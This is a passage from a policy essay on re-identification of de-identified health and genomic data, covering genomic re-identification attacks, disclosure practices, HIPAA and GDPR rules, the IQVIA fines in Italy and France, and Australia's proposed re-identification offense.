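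According to Barth-Jones, the *Forbes* journalist who had broken the story then identified a volunteer himself, contacted the person, and printed sensitive medical information along with details that might help readers work out who it was. All of this was already online, but hardly anyone would have looked for it. Barth-Jones refused to cite the article because he did not want to send it more readers.

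One volunteer, the lawyer and ethicist Michelle Meyer, learned of the attack from a tweet while watching the project's annual conference online. She was almost certain nobody had named her, because she had not given all three details. She had wanted to donate her data but was not ready to attach her name to it.

In *Reflections of a Re-Identification Target*, Meyer rejects the argument that volunteers agreed to being re-identified when they signed the consent form. The form also warned that someone might clone them or plant synthetic copies of their DNA at a crime scene, and nobody would take a signature as permission for that. She writes that a pickpocket is no less guilty if a sign warned of pickpockets. Others argued that volunteers had agreed to any research use of their data. Meyer replies that this would also permit researchers to publish the volunteers' names, which few people would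 accept.

Meyer also does not think good intentions settle the matter. She imagines security experts who pick tourists' pockets, hand back the wallets and explain how to avoid real thieves. Some tourists would still object, and in a re-identification "the wallet cannot be returned," because the researcher cannot forget whose record it is. Meyer might not care if a distant company linked her name to her health information, but she might care very much if a colleague at her own university did.

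Misha Angrist, a volunteer who sat on the board of the organization behind the project, answered Meyer in an open letter, *I Never Promised You a Walled Garden* (Angrist, 2013). Angrist asked how someone who knew the history of such attacks could be surprised, and why she did not simply leave. But Meyer was surprised that so many observers thought the attack did not matter, not that it could happen.

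Another volunteer, Jen Wagner, had put her own name on her data. In *Re-Identification Is Not the Problem. The Delusion of De-Identification Is* (2013), she wrote that the researchers could have made their point without trying to identify anyone, but had stayed within the consent form. She also noted that people who tried the demonstration at the conference had typed in their own details. That is a good defense of the demonstration, but it does not justify matching other people without asking them.

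Wilson (2013), in *Applying Information Privacy Norms to Re-Identification Demonstrations*, argues that a researcher who attaches a name to a record has collected a new piece of personal information. Because the volunteer's agreement was with the project and not with this researcher, Wilson concludes that the researcher should get ethics approval whatever the volunteer signed, just as they would to take a fresh DNA sample. In practice, US ethics boards have treated some of these experiments as exempt from review because the data is already public.

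The volunteers' reactions cannot settle the question either, because they varied so much. In The Jackson Laboratory's *Your genome under lock and key*, a writer who had read the project's consent form responded to the privacy risk with "a shrug." Meyer noticed that most of the named volunteers who told reporters they did not mind were wealthy or of retirement age, and so had less to lose.

### Finding DNA donors through their surnames

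The second attack came from Yaniv Erlich's group at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts. Most men inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their fathers. Family history websites let men post their surnames with their Y chromosome test results to find relatives. *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference* (Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker can use these sites to guess the surname of a man whose DNA is online without his name.

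They first tested the method on 911 men whose surnames they knew. After adjusting for how common each surname is, they estimated that it would give the right surname for about 12% of white American men, a wrong one for 5%, and no answer for the rest. A surname alone may fit thousands of men, but the attacker can add the donor's state and year of birth, which US health privacy law does not protect. With all three, the typical list has 12 men.

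Gymrek and colleagues then tried the method on real donors, using a public collection of DNA from Utah families that also included family trees and, in most cases, ages. Of the 32 men in the collection, they picked the 10 with the most complete Y chromosome data and found surnames for five. Using obituaries, genealogy websites and public record searches, they then identified three whole families, or nearly 50 people. Identifying each family took one person three to seven hours.

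Donors could be identified even if they had never used a genealogy website. In one case, the man who had posted his results was the donor's second cousin once removed. Women could also be identified, because once the attackers knew the family, they could find its other members in the family tree.

The team did not publish the families' names. It printed shortened family trees, randomly changed the sexes of some grandchildren, and gave the full analysis only to the journal's reviewers. It also told the organizations that had funded the original studies. NIH must have moved the donors' ages to a secure location before the paper came out, because the paper reports the move. Marpuri (2013), in *Researchers explore genomic data privacy and risk*, confirms that the ages were removed from all the websites in response to the attack.

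This made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. Anyone who had already copied the ages still had them. Gymrek and colleagues expected that deleting the relevant parts of the Y chromosome from the public data would not work for long, because attackers would be able to infer them from the rest of the chromosome. People also cannot change their DNA as they can a ZIP code, and genealogy databases have kept growing. According to *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, researchers in 2018 named a woman from her DNA alone, and a database that covers 2% of a population should include a third cousin of nearly everyone in that population.

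### Did the researchers need to name anyone?

Barth-Jones argues that the attack on the Personal Genome Project should not have gone ahead. In *Ethical Concerns, Conduct and Public Policy for Re-Identification and De-identification Practice*, he says that everyone already knew that birth date, sex and ZIP code were too risky to publish together. If researchers wanted a precise figure, they could calculate it without naming anyone, as he had done for Cambridge. He sees little purpose in identifying real people when a calculation is enough.

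He also objects when researchers pick people who are unusually easy to identify. Large Mormon families with a strong interest in genealogy made Utah an ideal place for the surname attack. Barth-Jones (2013), in *Public Policy Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks on Genomic Data Sets*, works out what would happen if a life insurer tried it on 100,000 American men. The insurer would get surnames for about 17,000. About 3,000 of these men would be the only person with that surname, age and state, but for about 900 of them the surname would be wrong. The insurer would correctly identify only about 2% of the men and turn away hundreds of good customers by mistake.

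His third complaint is that the surname attack was not new. In 2009 the geneticist Jane Gitschier had used the same kind of database to find possible surnames for donors in the same Utah collection. She and the University of Utah researchers who had the samples decided that checking the surnames would violate the donors' consent, so she did not check them, and she left them out of her paper. Barth-Jones suggests that Erlich's group merely turned a known weakness into a means of attack. He also quotes Jeffrey Botkin of the University of Utah, who said that publishing the method would "exacerbate the very risks they are concerned about."

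Angrist (2013), in *The first rule of genomic identifiability*, recalls that Erlich reacted angrily to a *Nature* article that seemed to imply others had already done what he did. The record mostly supports Erlich. Gitschier's surnames could each have fitted thousands of people, and the donors' ages were still online three years after her paper. NIH moved the ages only after someone had used them to find whole families. The surname study meets Barth-Jones's standard that something new should come of an attack, but the Personal Genome Project study probably does not.

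Erlich's rules for such research agree with Barth-Jones on many points. In *Breaking Good*, Erlich (2013) tells researchers to use artificial data if that is enough to prove the point, and otherwise to look for people who have already revealed their identity or agreed to take part. Researchers should identify anonymous people only as a last resort. Even then, the data should be public, the people should have accepted both the risk and unrestricted reuse, and the consequences should be slight, for example because the people have died.

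Researchers have good career reasons to ignore this advice. Narayanan (2013) admits in *Reidentification as Basic Science* that people take a result much more seriously when it reveals identities. He considers the Netflix attack the least scientifically interesting of his re-identification papers, yet it got by far the most attention. According to Barth-Jones, the journal's reviewers asked Erlich's group to prove that it could identify anonymous donors, after it had found the well-known geneticist Craig Venter from his published genome. Narayanan says he will attack a dataset only if doing so requires a new algorithm, and that he has mostly worked with pairs of datasets that were both already public.

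Skeptics add to this pressure when they dismiss a risk because nobody has documented a case. Sweeney and colleagues gave this as a reason for their attack on the Personal Genome Project and cited Barth-Jones, who protested that he had never doubted the risk. Sweeney's team could have documented a case less intrusively. The project's staff knew every volunteer's name and could have asked who was willing to be a target. Some would surely have agreed, since many were happy to post their genomes under their own names. The results would have been less representative, though, because people who agree to such a test may also be more careless about what they post.

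Attacks might also make future volunteers less willing to trust researchers. Barth-Jones fears that exaggerated reports will lead people to withdraw their data, and Gymrek and colleagues wrote that it would be "devastating" if the public stopped donating samples. Neither gives figures on how many people have done so. Meyer was still in the project and waiting for her genome results when she wrote her complaint. The best-documented loss came when institutions restricted access to data. Church, Heeney and colleagues note in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (2009) that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, joined NIH in closing public access to group-level results after the 2008 attack on genome studies.

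Withholding attacks can also damage trust, if volunteers later discover that researchers promised more privacy than they could provide. Church complained that the consent form for the 1000 Genomes Project, which used DNA from the Utah families, told donors both that identifying them would be very easy and that it would be very hard. A published attack gives the people who write these forms a reason to be clearer.

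### Ways to disclose an attack

A researcher who has found a weakness can disclose it in several ways, some of which can be combined.

| Method | What the data holder learns | What outsiders learn | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Which details made the matches possible, but no sooner than anyone else | The method, and sometimes who the people are | Anyone with a copy of the data can repeat the attack at once |
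| Coordinated disclosure (warning the holder first) | The same, with time to act | The method, after a delay | Old copies are still open to attack |
| Withholding the method | Everything, if the researcher shares it privately | That an attack worked, or nothing | The holder may do nothing, and someone else may find the method |
| Independent checking of matches | How many matches were right | The attack's precision | The checker also sees the names |
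| Attacking test data or volunteers | Whether the method can work | The method | Attackers can use the method on real files |
| Competitions | Which protections held up | The scores, and usually the methods | A protection that won may fail on other data |

Erlich thinks researchers have a duty to publish their methods, because otherwise the work is not research, but should leave out any intimate details they find. Of 14 short comments in Data Privacy Lab's *Making re-identification results public and scientific publication*, three call for giving the data holder time to fix the problem before publication, and another three would allow publication only with the consent of the people in the data.

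Erlich would warn the data holder only after a journal has accepted the paper. By then reviewers have checked the work, so the holder is more likely to believe it, and the publication date gives the holder a deadline. He also worries that reviewers will not be able to repeat the experiment if the holder changes the data during review. This reason is weak, since the researcher can keep a copy for them. Waiting also leaves people exposed for longer. The journal received the surname paper on August 31, 2012, accepted it on December 3 and published it on January 18, 2013. A warning on acceptance would have given NIH 46 days to act before publication, compared with 140 days for a warning on submission.

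Data holders sometimes act on a private warning, as when Harvard and MIT replaced the edX student file after Cohen reported a match. But on a Data Privacy Lab page, Sweeney describes telling the Census Bureau that she had re-identified people in one of its popular datasets. She says the Bureau refused to pay a grant it had promised her and asked her not to release the findings. She agreed, but several years later the Bureau was still releasing the data in the same vulnerable form. This is only her account, but it shows the danger of promising silence with no end date.

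Ideally, someone who already knows the names should check the matches. In the Personal Genome Project attack, the project's staff found that 84% of the names were correct, or up to 97% allowing for nicknames. This was less intrusive than the check in Washington State, where a reporter telephoned patients to ask whether the records were theirs. Barth-Jones points out that the federal rules for sharing some kinds of health data forbid recipients to contact patients. The staff should also tell the attacker only how many matches are correct, because revealing which ones are correct would confirm those people's identities. If the data holder refuses to help, a journal's reviewers could check the matches in confidence. One commenter on a Data Privacy Lab page suggested having an independent organization do the checking.

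Data holders can also commission an attack before they release the data, which is the only time they can completely correct a mistake. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *De-Identification*, the sponsor of the Heritage Health Prize, the contest to predict hospital stays, had Narayanan attack its insurance claims data before releasing it. Holders must be willing to look for weaknesses, though, and published attacks may persuade them to.

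Competitions test the defenders as well as the attackers. In Japan's PWS Cup, a yearly contest that began in 2015, each team de-identifies the same data and then tries to re-identify the records in the other teams' versions. Each version must also stay useful, so a team cannot win by deleting almost everything. Aircloak's bounties for attacks on Diffix, by contrast, tested only one product.

The drawback of contests is that the organizers decide what the attackers know. In Washington, Sweeney succeeded because she thought to look for patients in newspaper stories. If every team gets the same background information, a contest will show which techniques protect against attacks that use it, but it won't reveal a source that the organizers haven't thought of. Entrants might also neglect risks that earn no points.

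### A warning service for released data

In software, computer emergency teams collect reports of flaws and warn users. *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification* (Bruegger, 2025), a report for the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, proposes a similar body for de-identified data. Bruegger notes that nobody can prove a file is safe, because a failed attack shows only that one method did not work. Researchers therefore have to keep trying new attacks, and someone has to pass on what they find.

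Suppose a hospital de-identifies its records and shares them with a university. Under the proposal, the hospital would send the new body a digital fingerprint of the file, a contact address, and a description of the data and how it was de-identified. Both the hospital and the university would report the transfer, in case one of them forgot. A researcher who attacked the file would report the method and success rate, even if the attack failed. If it succeeded, the body would warn the hospital and every registered user.

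The body would also publish regular reviews of which protections still work, since most data holders cannot judge this themselves. Reports of failed attacks could be especially valuable because journals and newspapers prefer attacks that succeed, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each famous success. A register of every attempt would give a much better estimate of how often a given kind of protection fails.

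The warnings would matter because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data, and re-identification shows that the records were personal data after all. The hospital and the university would then have to delete the file, de-identify it more strongly, or protect it as the law requires. Holders would also have a reason to welcome attacks by researchers. If criminals re-identified the patients, the hospital would probably have to notify the regulator, and perhaps the patients too. Bruegger thinks it would probably not have to if a researcher re-identified them and kept the names confidential.

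The main difference from software is that, as Bruegger admits, "there is no equivalent to a fix." A user who is warned can delete the file but cannot make it safe. Bruegger says warnings could stop a vulnerable file from spreading further if every user had registered and obeyed the law. But users who got the file from someone else may never register, and those who want to misuse it have no reason to obey.

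To avoid helping attackers, the body would tell only registered users which files were vulnerable. But registering seems to take little more than a contact address and the file's fingerprint. A data broker could register for every file it had collected and wait for warnings to learn which ones were worth attacking. The body could reduce this risk by checking who its users are, but the paperwork would discourage some honest users.

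No such body exists yet. Setting one up would take a law or regulation, a database and permanent funding. Holders and users would need a legal or contractual duty to register. A government cannot simply order researchers to attack files, so Bruegger suggests encouraging them with prizes, conferences, competitions and research grants.

The researchers would also have legal problems. Anyone who expects to re-identify people is planning to process personal data, so the GDPR applies to the attack from the start. The researchers would need a legal basis and would have to limit the intrusion, for example by attacking only a sample of the records or by stopping before they attached names. Germany's law on the use of health data is a more serious obstacle. It prohibits anyone who receives data under it from processing that data to link it to individuals, and Bruegger fears that this would make the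 researchers' work an offense.

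## How does publishing attacks compare with regulating data releases?

A published attack usually comes after the data holder has released the data. A regulator can set conditions before release and apply them to many holders at once. But regulators need to know which releases are dangerous, and much of that knowledge came from attacks. They have tried fixed lists, open-ended standards and rules about the care a holder takes, and a new attack affects each of these differently.

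### The US list

Safe Harbor, the HIPAA standard that officials wrote after the Weld match, is a checklist. According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), a hospital must remove 18 categories of detail, from names and email addresses to full-face photographs and any other unique identifying code. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover, and it must put everyone aged 90 or over into one group. It can then share the data without following the rest of the privacy rules.

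A clerk can apply a list of identifiers to remove without knowing any statistics. Hospital staff who have never heard of Sweeney's Weld match still apply its lesson when they delete a birth date. Published attacks alone have rarely reached other data holders as effectively.

However, the list has not kept up with later attacks. Officials last amended that section of the rules in April 2024, but the 18 categories are still essentially the ones they adopted in 2000. None covers diagnoses, operations or drugs, although such details helped researchers match patients in Maine and Vermont to newspaper stories even after they had redacted the files to the Safe Harbor standard.

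The rule's one allowance for new knowledge is that a hospital can't rely on Safe Harbor if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition. But under 2012 guidance from the US health department, merely knowing about published re-identification studies does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital can therefore read about an attack on a file much like its own and lawfully keep relying on Safe Harbor.

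The alternative to the list is expert determination. The hospital hires someone with statistical expertise, who documents that the risk of re-identification is very small. The hospital can then keep details that the list would remove, such as exact dates. The rule does not say how small is "very small." One common method estimates the risk as

risk = chance that the recipient tries to identify people × chance that an attempt succeeds for a given patient.

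Suppose an attempt at re-identification would succeed for half the patients. If the expert thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the recipient will try, because it has signed a contract, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The expert might approve the file if the limit is 9%. If someone then publishes a better attack that would succeed for 95% of patients, the risk rises to 9.5% and the file no longer passes. This route can account for new attacks only if somebody repeats the calculation, so some experts put an expiry date on their certificates.

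In *Hacking HIPAA*, the lawyer Omar (2020) argues that such guidelines are so flexible that companies can call data de-identified even when a recipient could identify most of the patients. In the example, the file passed even though an attempt at re-identification would have identified half the patients. Omar adds that regulators and independent bodies rarely, if ever, check these claims.

Omar also describes how US data brokers follow patients. Pharmacies, insurers and laboratories install the same software, which replaces each patient's name with a code that is the same everywhere. A broker can then see that a customer of a drugstore in Cleveland later filled a prescription in Miami. One such broker, IMS Health, reported having 500 million "anonymous" patient records that tracked people over time. It later became part of IQVIA, a health data company. In 2026, two regulators ruled that IQVIA's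 European databases were not anonymous.

### Europe's open standard

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used," taking into account the cost, the time needed and the available technology. The regulation doesn't list details to remove, so a published attack can change a file's legal status without a change in the rules. When Erlich's group reported that identifying a family of DNA donors took three to seven hours, it gave European regulators the kind of figure they have to consider.

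In 2014 Europe's data protection regulators turned this test into three questions: can someone isolate one person's record, link it to other records about the same person, or infer something new about that person? They used AOL's search file as an example of why replacing names with numbers is not enough. According to Rijo, their opinion governed European practice for twelve years.

The law can take account of new attacks, but the regulators' guidance has lagged behind them. *Anonymity-washing* (Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2014 opinion treated k-anonymity as protection against isolating a person's record, though researchers have since shown that it isn't. In 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's regulators, was still preparing a replacement. Data holders also got conflicting advice because national authorities and courts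 disagreed about what counted as anonymous. In a 2024 review, the European Commission reported complaints that some authorities were stricter about anonymization than the law's risk-based approach justified.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this disagreement in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for an organization that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

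After this ruling, the weight of a published attack depends partly on what information the attacker used. Sweeney's attack on Washington's hospital data relied on newspapers and a cheap public records service, so almost any recipient could have done the same. An attack that relies on a bank's private customer file shows only what that bank could do, so a university with the same coded data could argue that the result does not apply to it.

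In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data that a company could not link to a person would not become personal for that company just because a later recipient might be able to link it. Data holders would then have less reason to worry about attacks by outsiders, who publish most attacks.

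### Regulating the care a holder takes

The law professors Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016) argue in *Anonymization and Risk* that the law should require data holders to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of re-identification before a release, rather than ask whether a file is anonymous. They think the law should tolerate some harm if a data holder has taken those steps. Their model is data security law, under which a company does not automatically break the law when a hacker gets in, but may do so if it neglected reasonable precautions.

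What is reasonable would depend on seven factors, including how sensitive the data is, who will receive it, and what they can do with it. A city might publish coarse taxi trips but let researchers see detailed hospital records only on the city's computers. Rubinstein and Hartzog would also ban misleading claims about de-identification and largely drop the word "anonymous" because it overstates the protection.

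US law already regulates data releases in part. In 2012 the FTC said data would fall outside its privacy framework if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly promises not to re-identify it, and binds recipients by contract to the same promise. California adopted similar conditions in 2020. FTC staff have also warned that a company may be deceiving consumers if it claims that hashing makes their data anonymous.

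If organizations releasing data had a duty of reasonable care, published attacks would automatically affect what counts as reasonable. After an engineer reversed New York's hashed taxi license numbers in 2014, a city that repeated the mistake would struggle to call its precautions reasonable. But Rubinstein and Hartzog would leave much of the detail to industry standards, and Omar complains that the US health data industry follows standards that are too lax. A regulator that defers to such standards may learn little from attacks.

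Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, consider estimates of re-identification risk unreliable, so they would put the burden of proof on data holders. They call their precautionary approach "weak" because it would discourage holders from releasing whole files to the public after ad hoc de-identification, rather than ban every release that lacks a proof of safety. For example, governments could require holders to disclose re-identification risks, or pay privacy theorists to work with the people who handle the data.

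On this view, a holder could not defend a release by saying that nobody had attacked it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that journals usually publish only the first use of a method, so later uses rarely appear in print. In 2001, for instance, students doing a class project at MIT identified 35% of the victims in a de-identified file of Chicago murders by comparing it with a government index of deaths. Criminals also have no reason to report their successful attacks.

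The two proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on risk estimates. The gap between estimates of 0.84% and 12.5% for the same insurance claims supports Narayanan and colleagues' skepticism. But a strict burden of proof would favor differential privacy and controlled access even where coarser data would be safe enough, and the 2020 census showed that the noise added for differential privacy can cause real problems for small places. A weaker burden of proof leaves room for judgment, so it still requires some estimate of risk.

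### The IQVIA case

In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. IQVIA had said the data was anonymous.

*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the doctors who supplied the data belonged to a scientific society and used the same practice-management software. IQVIA commissioned an add-on that copied records from this software. It also paid for the doctors' software subscriptions, and in return each doctor agreed to supply data continuously. IQVIA sent an extract to the society every six months and used the rest for studies that drug companies requested. The companies received totals, not individual records.

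The database linked each patient's records by a permanent code rather than by name. The code connected years of diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations to the patient's year of birth, sex and location. The Garante concluded that someone could isolate a patient and identify them with reasonable effort. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that the Garante considered this ability enough, whether or not IQVIA intended to use it.

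According to Hennis, IQVIA mainly argued that the code was a meaningless string and that an assessment based on k-anonymity had given the database a risk value of 3, which the company considered low. The Garante replied that scrambling a code makes it unreadable but leaves the record just as distinctive, and that k-anonymity covers only some of the columns. Cohen had found a similar weakness in the edX file. IQVIA had commissioned its assessments from a company in its own group.

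Some of the data was not de-identified. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into the free-text notes, and the add-on copied them. IQVIA had not checked what the add-on was collecting. As a result, the database directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health information on about 3,080 of them.

IQVIA also tried to rely on the SRB ruling, which can help a recipient that has no means of identifying anyone. The Garante replied that IQVIA was more than a recipient, because it had chosen the add-on, paid for the software and owned the database. It therefore held IQVIA responsible from the moment the records left the doctor's computer. Since the GDPR applied, IQVIA needed a legal basis for using the data, and it had none. It had also failed to inform patients properly, assess the risks or set a limit on how long it kept records, some of which dated back to 2001.

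According to EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, IQVIA must make the database comply with the law within 120 days if it wants to continue. Otherwise, the doctors must anonymize the records themselves, under safeguards the Garante has specified. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

The case began with the Garante's inspection of IQVIA in April 2025, not with a published attack. The Garante later combined its findings with a data breach that the company had reported itself. Neither the EDPB's summary nor the Garante's announcement, which imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reprints, mentions an outside researcher. The database would also have been hard for an outsider to attack, because IQVIA gave its clients only the results of its studies, whereas an academic could buy Washington's hospital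 file.

### Does regulation work without attacks?

The IQVIA case shows that a regulator can find and punish a weakness that nobody has published. According to the law firm CMS, the Garante also planned to check how Italian telecom companies anonymize their data, particularly in light of the SRB ruling.

An earlier Italian case shows what can go wrong when a regulator judges a file without testing it. THIN, a company that runs a similar database of medical records, had replaced each patient's identity with a random code and then hashed the code. It kept only the year of birth and grouped heights and weights into wide bands. An independent company then tried to identify people in the data, and THIN discarded any records that seemed at risk. In June 2023 the Garante nevertheless ruled that the data was not anonymous, because each patient's records still shared a code, and fined THIN €15,000.

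In *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023), the law firm Trevisan & Cuonzo objects that the Garante never showed how anyone could trace a code to a person, or what it would cost. The firm argues, for example, that if a database shows that a man in Milan born in 1993, who weighs between 70 and 80 kilos, was diagnosed with a viral infection on January 10, 2023, nobody can tell who he is.

That may be true of a single entry, but a fixed code connects it to all the man's other entries. Suppose 1,500 men in Milan share his year of birth and weight band, and one in 100 of them sees a doctor on any given day. A colleague who knows the date of one visit is left with about 15 men. A colleague who knows the dates of three visits should expect to find

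1,500 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0015

other men who fit by chance. The record that fits is almost certainly his, if he is in the database. These numbers are invented, and real visits cluster in winter and among people who are often ill, but the Garante had good reason to distrust fixed codes.

Trevisan & Cuonzo are still right that the Garante should have shown how identification could work. The independent company's failed attack was evidence in THIN's favor, but its strength depended on what the testers knew. Without knowing when patients saw their doctors, they could not have tried the colleague's method. A realistic attack with the data holder's cooperation would have settled this better than either side's argument about the meaning of "anonymous."

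Published attacks also helped to show the Garante what to look for. By 2023 the danger of fixed codes was well known. In 2006 bloggers and journalists had identified AOL users who were listed only by number. In 2014 a blogger showed that London's public bicycle data, which gave each customer a fixed number, revealed where those customers had been. Without these examples, a regulator might have accepted, as many data holders did, that a random code made a patient anonymous.

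Regulators can therefore act without an attack on the particular file, but they rely on what they have learned from earlier attacks. When they misread that research, they can spread the mistake widely, as the 2014 opinion did by encouraging data holders across Europe to trust k-anonymity.

### Do attacks work without regulation?

Some data holders respond to published attacks without any known order from a regulator. AOL withdrew its search file, and New York coarsened its taxi records. Both had released the data openly, and the flaws were easy for reporters to explain.

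In other cases, data holders acted only when a law made the weakness costly, as Netflix did after customers sued. The IQVIA database is a clearer example, because the company kept giving each patient a fixed code for years after researchers and journalists had exposed the danger. The doctors stopped sending it data in 2023, after the Garante ruled against THIN. Rijo reports that IQVIA kept using the existing database for studies, though less than before. The €15,000 fine on THIN therefore seems to have done more to change IQVIA's practice than years of published attacks on other kinds of data. The ruling probably mattered more than the amount, because its reasoning also applied to IQVIA's database.

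Rubinstein and Hartzog give another reason for doubt. They wrote in 2016 that privacy law remained "largely unchanged" after about fifteen years of famous attacks. They blamed the attention to dramatic cases, which they said kept people arguing about whether de-identification was dead and distracted them from other ways to protect data. They slightly overstate the lack of legal change, since Washington State had rewritten its law on hospital data in 2014. But that law applied only within the state, and the federal Safe Harbor list had not changed.

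### Who pays, who is covered and how soon

Publishing an attack can cost very little, as it did for Sweeney in Washington and for Cohen with the edX file, but the people whose records the attacker identifies lose privacy, and nobody asks them first. Regulation costs more, since taxpayers pay for inspectors and every data holder pays to comply, including those whose data was never in danger. Regulation can also hinder research. The Italian doctors' records no longer reach the IQVIA database, which had supported scientific and commercial studies.

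Neither approach does much for people whose privacy has already been harmed. The fine on IQVIA came to about €7 per patient, but the patients do not receive that money. CNIL, the French authority, says in *Health data* (2026) that it has no power to compensate people who complain to it.

The two approaches reach different data holders. Researchers can attack only the data they can obtain, usually files that a holder publishes or sells cheaply. Regulators can enter private companies, but only where a law applies. HIPAA does not bind the state agencies that collect and sell hospital records, so federal health privacy officials had no power to correct the weakness Sweeney exposed in Washington's file. Hardly any outside researcher, however, could have tested IQVIA's database. In the US, privately traded patient records may escape both researchers and regulators, since Omar says the brokers are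 secretive and regulators rarely check.

Regulators are not reliably faster than publicity, as these cases show:

| Case | What started it | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington hospital data | Published attack, June 2013 | Suspended sales, then a new law | Weeks, then 13 months |
| Netflix | Published attack, late 2006 | Cancelled its second contest, March 2010 | Three years and five months |
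| Cegedim Santé, French health software company | Inspections, 2021 | €800,000 fine, September 2024 | About three years |
| IQVIA in France | Television report, then inspections from July 2021 | €5 million fine, May 2026 | Nearly five years from the first inspection |
| IQVIA in Italy | Inspections, April 2025, and a breach it reported | €7 million fine, September 2026 | 17 months |

The Cegedim case, in EDPB's *Commercial prospecting*, also concerned non-anonymous health data that the company had passed to customers for studies without authorization. Regulators can also fine a company after it has corrected part of the problem. By the time of the decision, IQVIA had shown that it had repaired its security failings in France. The dates of the French inspections of IQVIA come from PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026).

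Publication has a clear advantage over regulation in keeping up with new techniques, because finding them is the purpose of an attack. The US list does not reflect the past 25 years of discoveries. The European test can take them into account, but someone has to notice them and bring a case, and the guidance that most data holders follow may be out of date in the meantime. An expert's certificate does not account for techniques discovered since the expert's last review.

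Regulation's greatest advantage over publishing attacks should be that it can protect people before any harm occurs. The French system comes closest to this. A company that wants to build a large health database generally needs CNIL's permission first, and CNIL handled 539 health applications in 2025. It authorized two IQVIA databases, one in 2018 with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and another in 2021 with data from several thousand doctors. It set conditions on security and on informing patients, and treated the records as personal data from the start.

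Setting conditions was not enough to ensure compliance. CNIL inspected IQVIA after a report on the television program *Cash Investigation* led people and associations to complain. None of the four pharmacies described in its findings had told customers that their data went to IQVIA. The pharmacies' software sent the data even when a customer had refused. IQVIA did not regularly check its access logs for unusual activity, so it could easily have missed someone misusing the records.

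IQVIA then relied on the SRB ruling to argue that the French data had been anonymous and that data protection law did not apply. CNIL rejected this because the fixed codes and detailed records made identification possible, and because before the ruling the company had never disputed that the data was personal. If IQVIA had won, the permit and all its conditions would have lost their legal basis. Under European law, then, whether any of these protections apply depends on whether someone could re-identify the patients. Published attacks are among the best evidence a regulator can use to decide that.

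## Should re-identification be a crime?

Regulators can use published attacks as evidence only if someone is free to carry them out. A ban on re-identification is meant for people who misuse released data, but researchers use much the same methods to expose weaknesses. Yakowitz proposed criminal penalties for improper re-identification in 2011. In 2016 the Australian government tried to create a re-identification offense, about three weeks after researchers reported a serious flaw in one of its health datasets.

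### The Medicare release

On August 1, 2016, Australia's Department of Health published billing records for a random 10% of the people in Medicare, the public health insurance system that covers almost all residents. The file had about 3 billion lines on roughly 2.5 million people, according to the national privacy regulator's report (OAIC, 2018). It covered nearly every Medicare service they used from 1984 to 2014 and nearly every subsidized prescription from 2003 to 2014.

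To protect patients' privacy, the department had given only a year of birth and one of four broad regions for each patient, and removed rare treatments and anyone over 100. It shifted dates by up to 14 days, using the same shift for all of a patient's dates so that researchers could still study the time between treatments. It also scrambled the numbers that identify patients and doctors.

The department published a description of the scrambling, which used each real number as the starting value for a random number generator. These generators always produce the same output from the same starting value. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne guessed which method the department had used and worked backward to the doctors' real numbers. They pointed out that giving each doctor a randomly chosen number would have avoided the problem.

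On September 8 the Melbourne team reported the weakness to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The bureau told the department, which took the data down the same day. By then people had downloaded it about 1,500 times. An unrelated group on social media had already discussed breaking the numbers in the same way, so the weakness would probably have become known before long even if the Melbourne team had said nothing.

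On September 28 the Attorney-General, George Brandis, announced that re-identifying published government data would become a crime. When the government disclosed the flaw a day later, it described Teague's warning as "an alert made in the public interest," according to iTnews' *Health pulls Medicare dataset after breach of doctor details*.

### The Australian bill

The bill reached the Senate on October 12. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report sets out the bill's terms. Anyone who intentionally re-identified data that a federal agency had published as de-identified, or gave the result to anyone but the agency, could face two years in prison or a fine of 120 "penalty units." The fine came to A$21,600 at the rate given in a parliamentary briefing by Neilsen (2017), *Privacy Amendment (Re-identification Offence) Bill 2016*. The offenses would apply from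 September 29, 2016, the day after the announcement, regardless of when the bill passed.

The bill exempted agencies, their contractors and anyone who had an agreement with an agency. The minister could exempt others in the public interest, and Parliament could not overturn the minister's choice. A defendant would have to produce evidence that an exemption applied.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague told the committee in *Comments on the proposed amendments to the Privacy Act to criminalise re-identification* (2016) that they would not have found the flaw under such a law. This was probably too strong, because the bill did not cover state bodies, which include most Australian universities, or people working for them. But it was unclear whether the bill covered students, staff at the federally created Australian National University, or academics acting on their own initiative. A security researcher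 with no university post would have needed an agreement or the minister's permission.

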